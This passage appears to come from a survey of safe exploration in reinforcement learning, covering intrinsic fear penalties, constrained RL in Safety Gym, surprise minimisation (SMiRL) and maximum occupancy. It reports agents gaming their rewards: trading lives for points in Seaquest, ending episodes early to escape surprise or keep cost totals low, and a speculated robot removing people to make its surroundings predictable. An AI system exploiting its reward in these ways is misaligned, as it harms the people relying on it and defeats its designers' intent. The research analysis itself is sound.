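Exploring less and less often doesn't prevent this. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores only about 14 times in its first million steps, but infinitely often over an unlimited lifetime. The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), explores more often when it expects to gain more information, and its probability of exploring also goes to zero. It is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to it. A second version of the theorem reaches a slightly weaker conclusion for agents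 whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that a practical agent with a curiosity reward will destroy itself. An agent trained with PPO and RND is not guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Its bonus fades, its policy settles, and it may never try most of the available plans. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent could run safely for longer than anyone would use it.

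The danger comes from requiring the agent to eventually rule out every possible missed opportunity, whether or not it uses intrinsic rewards to do so. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, doesn't meet this requirement and may stop exploring when the risk seems too great.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has an initial probability of one half of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 on their normalised scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give one falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never takes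 that risk again, though it may miss a large reward as a result.

"Incapacitated" can also sound worse than it is. A chess program can't destroy itself by playing chess, and Cohen and colleagues say they would not call it incapacitated. If designers could make every catastrophe inaccessible before the agent started, the theorem would still hold and the agent would be safe, so the theorem is a warning about environments where designers can't do this.

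### Using uncertainty as a reason for caution

Cohen and colleagues also built an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Mentee uses information gain to decide when to ask for help, rather than as a reward for entering unknown places. Over time, it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as its mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. It can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs, because the guarantee does not cover safety.

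Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than Inq, two other asymptotically optimal agents and its own mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into a trap. The comparison is uneven because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were, but the method is designed to use such a mentor.

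Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, strengthened this approach for environments where some mistakes are permanent. Their agent can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar states. They proved that its total loss compared with the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the per-step average of each goes to zero.

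Prediction error can serve the same purpose. The driving system in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a safety intervention more likely when its model predicts the next state poorly.

Without a mentor, an agent may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studied an agent that can choose between a safe reward of zero and an action whose losses have no limit. He argues that when mistakes are irreparable, the agent should be pessimistic about the unknown rather than optimistic, and should prefer inaction when it has too little evidence. But he proved that if every situation is too unlike anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile.

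## Learned fear: penalties for states that precede a catastrophe

Most of the intrinsic rewards described so far attract an agent to certain states, but an intrinsic reward can also be a penalty that keeps it away. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained agents with a penalty for states like those that had led to earlier catastrophes. They wanted to correct a fault in DQN, which can learn to avoid a fatal mistake and later start making it again.

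### Why an agent repeats a fatal mistake

When an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, a low estimate for a fatal action stays low, whatever the agent learns about other states. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so learning about other states can overwrite that estimate, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

As a DQN agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, it becomes more likely to forget the danger. DQN usually trains on random samples from a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent avoids the catastrophe, no new examples of it enter the buffer and the old ones eventually drop out. Nothing in the training data then keeps the value estimates for the fatal actions low, so they can drift upwards until the agent tries one again. A larger penalty for dying doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the examples.

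Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting. Suppose an agent falls 100 times in its first million steps and never again, and each update uses 32 random past steps. About one update in 310 includes a fall after a million steps, but only about one in 31,000 does after 100 million. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

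Adventure Seeker is a small game built to show the effect. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each step moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the run ends. Walking from the middle straight over the right edge earns about 37 in total, while staying near 0.9 earns about 900 every thousand steps. A good policy therefore moves right on the lower part of the hill and left near the top. DQN quickly learned such a policy, but after more training it always moved right.

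### A second network that keeps the examples

The remedy, called *intrinsic fear*, adds a second neural network that estimates how dangerous a state is. Training works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the *fear radius*. The earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer.
2. The second network, the *fear model* F, trains on batches drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. It learns to output a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe.
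3. The Q-network trains on its usual data, but the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value it is supposed to learn.

With the penalty, the learning target for a step that leads to state s′ is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the task reward, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and λ is the *fear factor*. If the episode ends at s′, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues increased λ gradually from zero because training was then more stable.

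For example, suppose the fear radius is 5, λ is 40, and an episode of Adventure Seeker ends with a fall after 60 steps. The last five states go into the danger buffer and the first 55 into the safe buffer. If the fear model later gives a similar state near the edge a probability of 0.9, the target for entering it drops by 36, whereas the task reward for a single step is at most 1.

The danger buffer keeps every example, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. Half of every batch for the fear model comes from this buffer, so a fall from a million steps ago can still influence the model as much as a recent one. The Q-network can still forget, but if its policy drifts back towards the edge, the agent receives penalties several steps before it would fall, so it can correct the policy without dying first.

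### Deaths in two small tasks and three games

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary DQN agents kept dying periodically.

A fear radius of 5 was too short for Cart-Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. Plain DQN settled at a constant failure rate. With the short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps but others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the successful runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5 in less dangerous states. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20, and these agents did far better than plain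 DQN.

They also tested a simpler remedy, training the Q-network more often on the stored catastrophes, but it did not improve on DQN. This suggests that the agent needs a signal in the states leading up to a catastrophe, and that training more often on the catastrophes themselves is not enough.

In three Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. Intrinsic fear raised the task reward in all three games, and in Asteroids it also reduced the number of catastrophes. In Freeway, the player scores only when the chicken gets all the way across the road. Plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. The penalty probably helped with exploration here, because the agent could learn from each collision before it had ever scored. However, the plain DQN agent was trained only briefly. In the 60-game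 Atari study described earlier, agents using only ε-greedy exploration reached about 34 points in Freeway after much longer training.

In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish and must surface for air, the reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to exchange lives for points. A fixed penalty makes this possible because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the fear model classifies all five states before a lost life as dangerous, the penalties add up to about 2.5, ignoring discounting. The agent then gains from any risky move that brings more than 2.5 in extra reward, even if it loses a life.

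### How much task reward can fear cost?

The fear penalty doesn't have the form of potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Suppose each task reward lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the task, π*, spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Let J(π) be the average task reward per step under policy π, and D(π) the fraction of time it spends in danger states. If the fear model is perfect, the average reward including the penalty is

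J_fear(π) = J(π) − λD(π)

Let π_fear be the best policy for this combined reward. Then

J(π_fear) ≥ J_fear(π_fear) ≥ J_fear(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε

The first inequality holds because the penalty can only lower the average. The second holds because π_fear maximizes the combined reward. The third holds because π* incurs the penalty at most a fraction ε of the time. The agent therefore loses at most λε of average task reward by training with fear.

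With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, or half a percent of the largest possible reward. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the same ε would allow a loss of up to 0.4 per step, so a strong penalty is safe for the task only if the best policy almost never needs to enter danger states. With a larger fear radius, the agent is penalized earlier, but more states are labeled as dangerous, and the best policy may have to pass through some of them.

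The second inequality also implies that π_fear spends no more time in danger states than π* does, since otherwise it would have to earn more task reward than the best policy. But the theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes during training, and it holds even for λ = 0, when the agent has no protection. If π* never enters a danger state, it is also a best policy for the combined reward, so a perfect learner would gain nothing from the penalty. The penalty is useful because DQN doesn't reliably find or keep such a policy, much as the foraging bird needed a bonus because its model of the world was wrong.

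A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks in proportion to λ/N, where N is the number of labelled examples. One weakness is that the examples come from earlier policies, while the errors that matter occur in the states the current policy visits. An appendix therefore adds a term for the change in policy during training.

### What the agent needs to know beforehand

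Intrinsic fear is only partly intrinsic, because the agent computes the penalty from its own record but someone has to label the catastrophes. In the Atari games, the loss of a life serves as the label. For the cleaning robot, the designer would have to decide that falling is bad and provide a sensor that detects falls. The label doesn't depend on whether the robot is looking for its charger or vacuuming a carpet, so it could be reused across jobs. But unlike novelty, it requires a judgement about what is harmful.

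The agent also has to experience some catastrophes before it can learn to fear them, because the danger buffer starts empty. Up to 14 deaths do no harm in Adventure Seeker, but 14 falls down the stairs would probably destroy the robot. The fear model has no examples of kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. The method is therefore better suited to preventing repeated accidents than first ones.

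### Fear from other people's examples

Animals can learn to fear something from the reactions of others, without being hurt themselves. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to give an agent the same ability. They used Sidewalk, a simulated environment in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and gets a task reward only for reaching a goal. Some places are fatal, but dying only ends the episode and brings no penalty.

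Before training, the researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached a fatal place and 38 in which it moved in other directions. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. During training, it compared the agent's last three images with the stored examples and penalized the agent if the estimated probability of danger was above a threshold. The higher the threshold, the more closely a situation had to resemble the dangerous examples to be penalized.

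The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes each, with PPO as the learning algorithm. An episode lasted at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Episode length (steps) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

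Since the agents almost never reached the goal, a longer episode mostly means that the agent died later or not at all. With the middle threshold, episodes were 18% longer than without fear, a modest gain given the variation between runs. The high threshold gave no such gain. These rewards don't support the claim by Sanchez and colleagues that their agent can solve environments of this kind. The researchers cite an agent that averaged 0.769 when guided by a known good policy. They attribute the low task reward to PPO's weak exploration, which a fear penalty doesn't fix.

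The agent whose fear penalty was based on single images died sooner than the agent with no fear penalty. It received a small penalty at every step, even in safe places, which favours an early death just as subtracting a constant from every reward does. A fear penalty therefore has to be close to zero in safe states, or it can make the agent die sooner.

Supplied examples let the agent fear a danger it has never experienced, but the agents in this experiment could still die while they learned. Someone also had to produce the examples by steering an agent towards the fatal places. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would need a supervised test or a recording of someone else's accident.

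### A cap on harm instead of a price

The Seaquest result shows a general difficulty with penalties. The designer has to choose λ before training without knowing how much harm the resulting policy will do. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), make this objection to fixed penalties in general: if the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They recommend *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the designer specifies how much harm is acceptable:

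maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t is the task reward at step t, and c_t is a separate cost, usually 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The cap on the expected total cost per episode is d.

A common way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty automatically. The agent maximises its return minus ω times its cost, and after each round of experience the algorithm updates

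ω ← max(0, ω + k(average cost − d))

where k is a small step size. Suppose the cap is 25 and k = 0.01. If the average episode contains 60 unsafe steps, ω rises by 0.35. If the average later falls to 20, ω drops by 0.05. Chen and colleagues' method for adjusting the weight of an intrinsic reward works in a similar way. Under a cap, an agent can't justify more harm by earning more points, as it can with a fixed price.

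Ray and colleagues tested this approach in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. In 18 of them, one of three robots has to reach places, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles such as hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. The researchers set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%. They recorded the *cost rate*, the fraction of all training steps that were unsafe, separately from the finished policy's violations.

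The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with plain PPO set to 1. TRPO is a learning algorithm related to PPO, and CPO is a constrained version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at each update.

| Method | Task return | Final cost above the cap | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
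| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods reduced unsafe steps during training by about three quarters, and their final policies nearly met the cap. They also lost between two thirds and three quarters of the task return. With the four-legged robot, they earned 0% and 5% of PPO's return, although plain PPO had learned to control it. CPO often exceeded the cap, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures used in the original CPO experiments. The predictor served a similar purpose to the fear model, so the two approaches can be combined.

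The unsafe steps in Safety Gym are much milder than catastrophes. A robot that enters a hazardous area receives a cost of 1 and carries on. The cap also applies to the average cost per episode, so 39 episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 1,000 would satisfy it. For harm that can't be undone, the designer would have to set the cap close to zero.

### Exploring under a cap before there is a task

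Capping the time an agent spends in harmful states can also limit the harm from intrinsic rewards. In the earlier example with one harmful state among 20, a maximum-entropy policy spends 5% of its time there. If the designer caps this at 1%, the highest possible entropy falls only from 4.32 to 4.29 bits. When the harmful states are a small part of the environment and don't block the way to other states, exploring safely may therefore reduce coverage very little.

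Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, trained agents to explore in this way without any task reward. Their method, Constrained Entropy Maximization, estimates entropy from the distances between visited states, since states far from their neighbours indicate wide coverage. A Lagrangian weight keeps the average cost below a cap. They compared the method with an entropy-maximising method that has no cap (MEPOL) and with two safe methods that encourage varied actions, one of which also gave an intrinsic reward for reaching states far from earlier ones.

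MEPOL explored widely in all five test environments, including two from Safety Gym, but it covered the dangerous areas and exceeded the safety limit. This is direct evidence that a reward for coverage can lead an agent into harmful states. Only Yang and Spaan's method ended with a policy that explored well and stayed within the limit. The two other safe methods met the limit but explored poorly in three of the five environments.

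The researchers then used the exploration policies to guide new agents that had to learn a task in the two Safety Gym environments. Agents guided by MEPOL learned quickly but were not clearly safer than agents that started from scratch. Agents guided by a very cautious policy stayed safe but did worse at the task than those that started from scratch. The policy trained with entropy and a cap gave both high task rewards and safe training. The comparison somewhat favours the capped policy over MEPOL, because the capped policy could also take over when the new agent began to act unsafely. The researchers switched off this protection for the agents guided by MEPOL because the MEPOL policy was unsafe.

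In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) describe earlier practical methods of this kind, including Yang and Spaan's, as heuristic because they lack guarantees of finding the best policy. Existing theoretical results concern averages over all the policies tried in training, so a policy with no cost can offset one with a cost of twice the cap. Wolf and colleagues instead penalise the square of any excess over the cap. They prove that in finite environments the final policy comes close to the highest entropy the cap allows, and that its expected violation is small. Like Yang and Spaan's results, this guarantee covers the final policy and doesn't limit the harm done during training.

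### Harm done while the agent is learning

Ray and colleagues note that standard learning methods without a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This resembles the problem Lipton and colleagues found with DQN, and a cap doesn't remove it. The fear experiments counted deaths, while Safety Gym counts unsafe steps that the robot survives, so the two sets of results can't show which approach prevents more harm during training.

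Constrained methods look less safe in later tests than the average cost rates suggest. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty and CPO repeatedly violated the safety constraint in two Safety Gym tasks, especially early in training but also after their policies had settled. A newer method, Sauté RL, was much safer but still failed in some episodes and earned much less reward during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the permitted amount of harm on a schedule can significantly reduce violations during training.

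Total cost can hide some of the harm. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that agents may learn to end an episode early, which keeps the total low. It proposes measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row, because a long run of them may be more serious than the same number of isolated ones.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its method with ten constrained algorithms in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later and larger benchmark, with the permitted cost set to zero. It ranks a method as best on task reward only if the method's safety probability is at least 50%, which would be a very low standard for preventing catastrophes. In *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025), Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues rewarded several agents for varied observations while limiting the harm done by each agent and by the team. They report up to 50% less unsafe behaviour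 than common methods, with equal or better task performance.

Another option is to train a guide in a controlled environment where unsafe actions are allowed. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train the guide without a task reward. In the real task, where safety violations are unacceptable, the guide helps a new agent choose safe actions until that agent is reliable. The guide can protect the new agent only from dangers that the controlled environment reproduces well enough for the guide to learn.

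## Tetris and falling robots: staying alive by avoiding surprise

Unlike fear penalties and cost caps, a reward for avoiding surprise doesn't require anyone to define harm beforehand. It relies on accidents being unusual. A robot that has been upright all day has little experience of lying at the bottom of the stairs, so it may learn not to fall if it earns more reward in familiar states.

### A reward for familiar states

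Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents on this kind of reward. Each step of an episode works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. A model fitted to the states seen so far in this episode gives s a probability, and the agent receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward.
3. The algorithm adds s to the record and refits the model.

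r_intrinsic = log p_θ(s)

θ stands for the parameters of the model. The record starts afresh with each episode, and after a batch of episodes an ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy. The average reward can't be higher than minus the entropy of the states the agent visits. To earn more, the agent therefore has to keep to a narrow range of states, which is the opposite of what a maximum-entropy agent does.

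For a simulated humanoid robot, the model keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each measurement of the body. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

r_intrinsic = −Σ [log σ_i + (s_i − μ_i)² / 2σ_i²]

Suppose we measure only the robot's lean, in degrees, and the mean lean so far is zero. The table gives the reward for a small lean and a large lean, each after a steady episode and after a turbulent one.

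| Lean now | Steady so far (σ = 5) | Turbulent so far (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| 30° | −19.6 | −4.1 |

The penalty for leaning by 30° could be 19.6 or 4.1, and the current lean alone does not determine which. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, as well as the current lean. The reward for any next state then depends only on the policy's inputs, as standard learning algorithms assume.

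With this information, the policy can also take into account how its actions will change the model. A robot whose lean varies with σ = 5 averages a reward of −2.1 per step, compared with −3.5 at σ = 20, so accepting some surprise now can increase total reward if it makes the robot steadier later. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room, and the doors changed position every episode. The best policies searched for the doors, although this raised their surprise at first. But the agent found the safe room only after the researchers added a count bonus. The two rewards can work together because the bonus depends on all of the agent's training, while surprise depends only on the current episode.

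### Tetris, fireballs and falls

The Tetris test used a board 4 cells wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer died. It did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which was −1 for each death and 0 otherwise. It cleared rows because a low board resembled the boards it had already seen. Agents rewarded for novelty, with either ICM or RND, instead built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell during training.

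Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise gave the agent a denser signal than the true reward. A badly placed piece changes the surprise reward immediately, while the penalty for dying comes only when the game ends.

In two scenarios from the game Doom, enemies throw fireballs and the score is the number of fireballs that hit the agent. The surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge, while the novelty-seeking agents did worse over time. The researchers plot the damage over six runs but give no single figure for the reduction.

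The humanoid had to stay on its feet in three situations:

- **Cliff.** It started at the edge in a random pose, moving forward at 1 metre per second. It learned to brace itself against the ground and stop.
- **Treadmill.** The platform moved backwards at 1 metre per second. The robot learned to jump forward, which kept it on the platform for longer.
- **Pedestal.** Random forces pushed the robot and boxes of different sizes hit it. It learned to stay on top reliably.

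Averaged over 12 runs, surprise minimisation reduced the share of episodes with a fall in all three environments. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, because every fall looked a little different. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of intrinsic reward can increase or reduce accidents. Adding a novelty bonus to the surprise-minimising reward still improved the robot's walking on the treadmill, where it had explored too little to find a good gait.

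The researchers also added the surprise reward to a task reward, weighted so that the two were similar in size. In Tetris and the easier Doom scenario, agents learned faster than with the task reward alone, whereas novelty bonuses generally made them much worse. In the harder Doom scenario and a walking task, agents learned substantially faster and died or fell much less often. Walking improved further when the model started with eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long, instead of an empty record.

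### When ending the game is the quiet option

Berseth and colleagues set up Tetris and Doom so that the agents could not escape surprise by dying. In early versions, the Doom agent ended the episode as soon as it could, because this returned it to a familiar starting state, so they had to make it invulnerable during training. The Tetris agent quickly lost by piling its pieces into a single, orderly tower. They changed the game so that a full board emptied and the same episode continued.

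Another reason for this behaviour in Tetris is that the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. An agent that dies early can therefore lose less reward in total than one that survives for longer. The same was true of the robot that lost reward for every step before it docked.

A physical robot can't be invulnerable, and if its reward stops when it breaks, breaking may count as a low-surprise outcome. The humanoid results depend less on whether episodes have a fixed length. With fixed-length episodes there too, the robot still fell less on the cliff and the pedestal, although it had trouble learning on the treadmill.

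### The dark room

In all these tests, things go wrong for the agent even if it does nothing. Berseth and colleagues chose them for this reason and call such environments unstable. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by a surprise-minimising agent, an RND agent and an agent acting at random. The table shows some of the differences from the random agent, averaged over three runs.

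| Environment | RND minus random | Surprise minimisation minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, harder scenario | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In the Doom scenario, random behaviour already leads to as much disorder as novelty seeking does, and a skilled agent can remove a lot of it. Berzerk has little disorder to remove. The researchers expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games.

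In a quiet environment, the agent can earn the reward by doing nothing. Critics have long raised the same objection to the theory that inspired the method, Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. If animals only wanted to avoid surprise, they would find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, calls staying in the dark room a biological dead end and concludes that there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise.

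Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what an animal expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, natural selection has made animals averse to states such as dehydration, and most would be highly surprised to be shut in a dark room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that minimising prediction error over the long term favours curious actions that lead out of the room.

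The first reply doesn't help an agent whose model starts empty, because after an hour in a dark room it expects a dark room. A designer can supply expectations, as in the walking task. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues started the model with a picture of a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to match. But then the designer is again describing the desired result, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The second reply fits the search for the safe room, although the agent there was escaping from enemies.

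Belikov proposes changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and an agent loses control of its movements when its energy runs low, the agent can't stay in one comfortable place for ever. He has only proposed this experiment, mainly for agents that maximise empowerment. For a surprise-minimising agent, running out of energy would also have to be surprising, or staying in the dark until that happened would remain a good policy.

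### Choosing between order and disorder

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) confirmed the problem in a maze with no moving parts. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise stood still, while one rewarded for seeking surprise found the goal. In Tetris, the agent rewarded for avoiding surprise did well. The researchers therefore built an agent that learns which of the two rewards to use.

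Before each episode, a simple selection algorithm chooses either log p_θ(s) or −log p_θ(s) as the reward for the whole episode. Afterwards it scores the choice by

f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states in that episode and H_random the average entropy under random actions. The algorithm usually picks the option with the higher average score but keeps trying the other one occasionally. Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 20. If avoiding surprise lowers this to 8 and seeking surprise raises it to 24, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so the agent settles on avoiding surprise. The idea is that an agent whose entropy differs greatly from that of random behaviour must be controlling something.

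The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it reached the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it consistently survived to the limit of 200 steps. In Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a road, the observations were images. The adaptive agent scored slightly higher there than the agent that always sought surprise, and the agent that always avoided surprise scored zero. Avoiding surprise could still look good in a count of accidents, because a chicken that never crosses the road is probably hit less often.

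A third environment, where the task was to catch butterflies flying about at random on a map, showed a weakness of the selection rule. On a large map of 32 × 32 cells, the adaptive agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a 10 × 10 map, where even a random agent caught most of them, catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the adaptive agent settled on avoiding them. It also avoided them on large maps crowded with butterflies, because random movement caught so many that avoiding them changed the entropy more than catching them did.

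In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as random agents, so controlling entropy was a poor guide to the task. The rule selects whatever the agent can influence most, whether or not this is useful or safe. If a cleaning robot could increase the disorder in a flat more by pulling down shelves than it could reduce it by tidying up, the rule would favour pulling down shelves.

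### Staying alive to keep options open

An agent can also value survival because it wants variety. Under the maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, the agent maximises

V = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t))]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the importance of each. Unlike a novelty bonus, this reward doesn't fade as the agent gains experience.

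With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses evenly among nine actions earns log 9, or about 2.2, at each step, and continuing forever is worth about 220. A dead agent has only one "action", to stay dead, so its entropy is zero from then on. Entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative, so dying can never be worth more than staying alive. No one has to add a penalty for dying, but the agent's model has to represent that death leaves no choices.

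For α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(γ × expected value of the next state)

If two actions lead to states worth 10 and 9.9, the agent takes the first about 52% of the time and the second 48%. If the second action instead leads to death, which has value 0, the agent takes it only about once in 20,000 times. The agent therefore varies its behaviour when little is at stake and behaves almost the same way every time when it is close to danger. But it gives every available action some probability, so it never rules out a fatal action completely.

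Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with some food. The agent used up energy at every step and died when it had none left. It wandered through all four rooms and headed directly for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed mostly near one food source, and one that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

In another grid, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. It lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for being alive went clockwise 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot trained without any task reward learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump or spin.

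The researchers gave the reward-trained agents just enough random actions to match the average lifetime of their own agent, so these comparisons show that their agent behaves more variedly, not that it survives longer. When a cart had to balance a pole, their agent swung the pole widely from side to side, while an agent rewarded for staying alive kept it close to upright, the safest position. Giving weight to unpredictable results can be riskier still. With β above zero, the cart spent more time in the half of the track where its controls sometimes failed, which in some settings shortened its life considerably.

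*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) measured this trade-off in a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent could find out whether a corner contained food only by going there. The paper compared maximum occupancy with active inference, a method based on the free energy principle in which the designer states which outcomes the agent should prefer. Here the designer marked only running out of energy as undesirable. Another setting controlled how consistently the agent chose the action it rated best.

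At the setting where both agents lived about equally long, the maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two corners 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. Making the active-inference agent's choices more consistent lengthened its life but kept it around one corner. The entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7, equivalent to visiting about 2 cells evenly instead of 15. A designer who cares only about survival would probably choose this more cautious agent.

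Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes maximum occupancy as reversing the usual view of motivation, in which curiosity serves to find rewards. Under maximum occupancy, rewards matter because they let the agent go on living and exploring. This is a claim about what drives behaviour in general, but the simulations show only that the principle can produce such behaviour in small worlds with energy limits.

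### A pet behind a fence

All these signals concern what happens to the agent. Whether they also protect anyone else depends on what the agent observes and on how others affect its reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues studied this with an agent that could open or close a fence by pressing a lever. When closed, the fence confined a pet that moved at random, but it did not restrict the agent.

With β = 0, the agent was rewarded only for the variety of its own actions. It left the fence open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly on the side where it had started. With β = 1, the agent was also rewarded for the pet's unpredictable movements, and it left the fence open almost all the time, even though this meant using the lever less. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism.

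The agent gives the pet more freedom, but its reward measures the pet's unpredictability, not its welfare. The agent could earn the same kind of reward from a machine that produced random numbers. If the open fence led to a busy road, the agent would have a reason to keep the pet off the road only if its model predicted that a dead pet stops moving.

A surprise-minimising agent would have a reason to close the fence, because a confined pet is easier to predict. Berseth and colleagues did not test this, but the butterfly experiment is consistent with it. The agent caught the butterflies because fewer moving creatures made the map more predictable. In the Atari game Carnival, surprise minimisation also reduced the number of moving objects. Removing targets is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same reward might try to remove people or animals because they make its surroundings less predictable.

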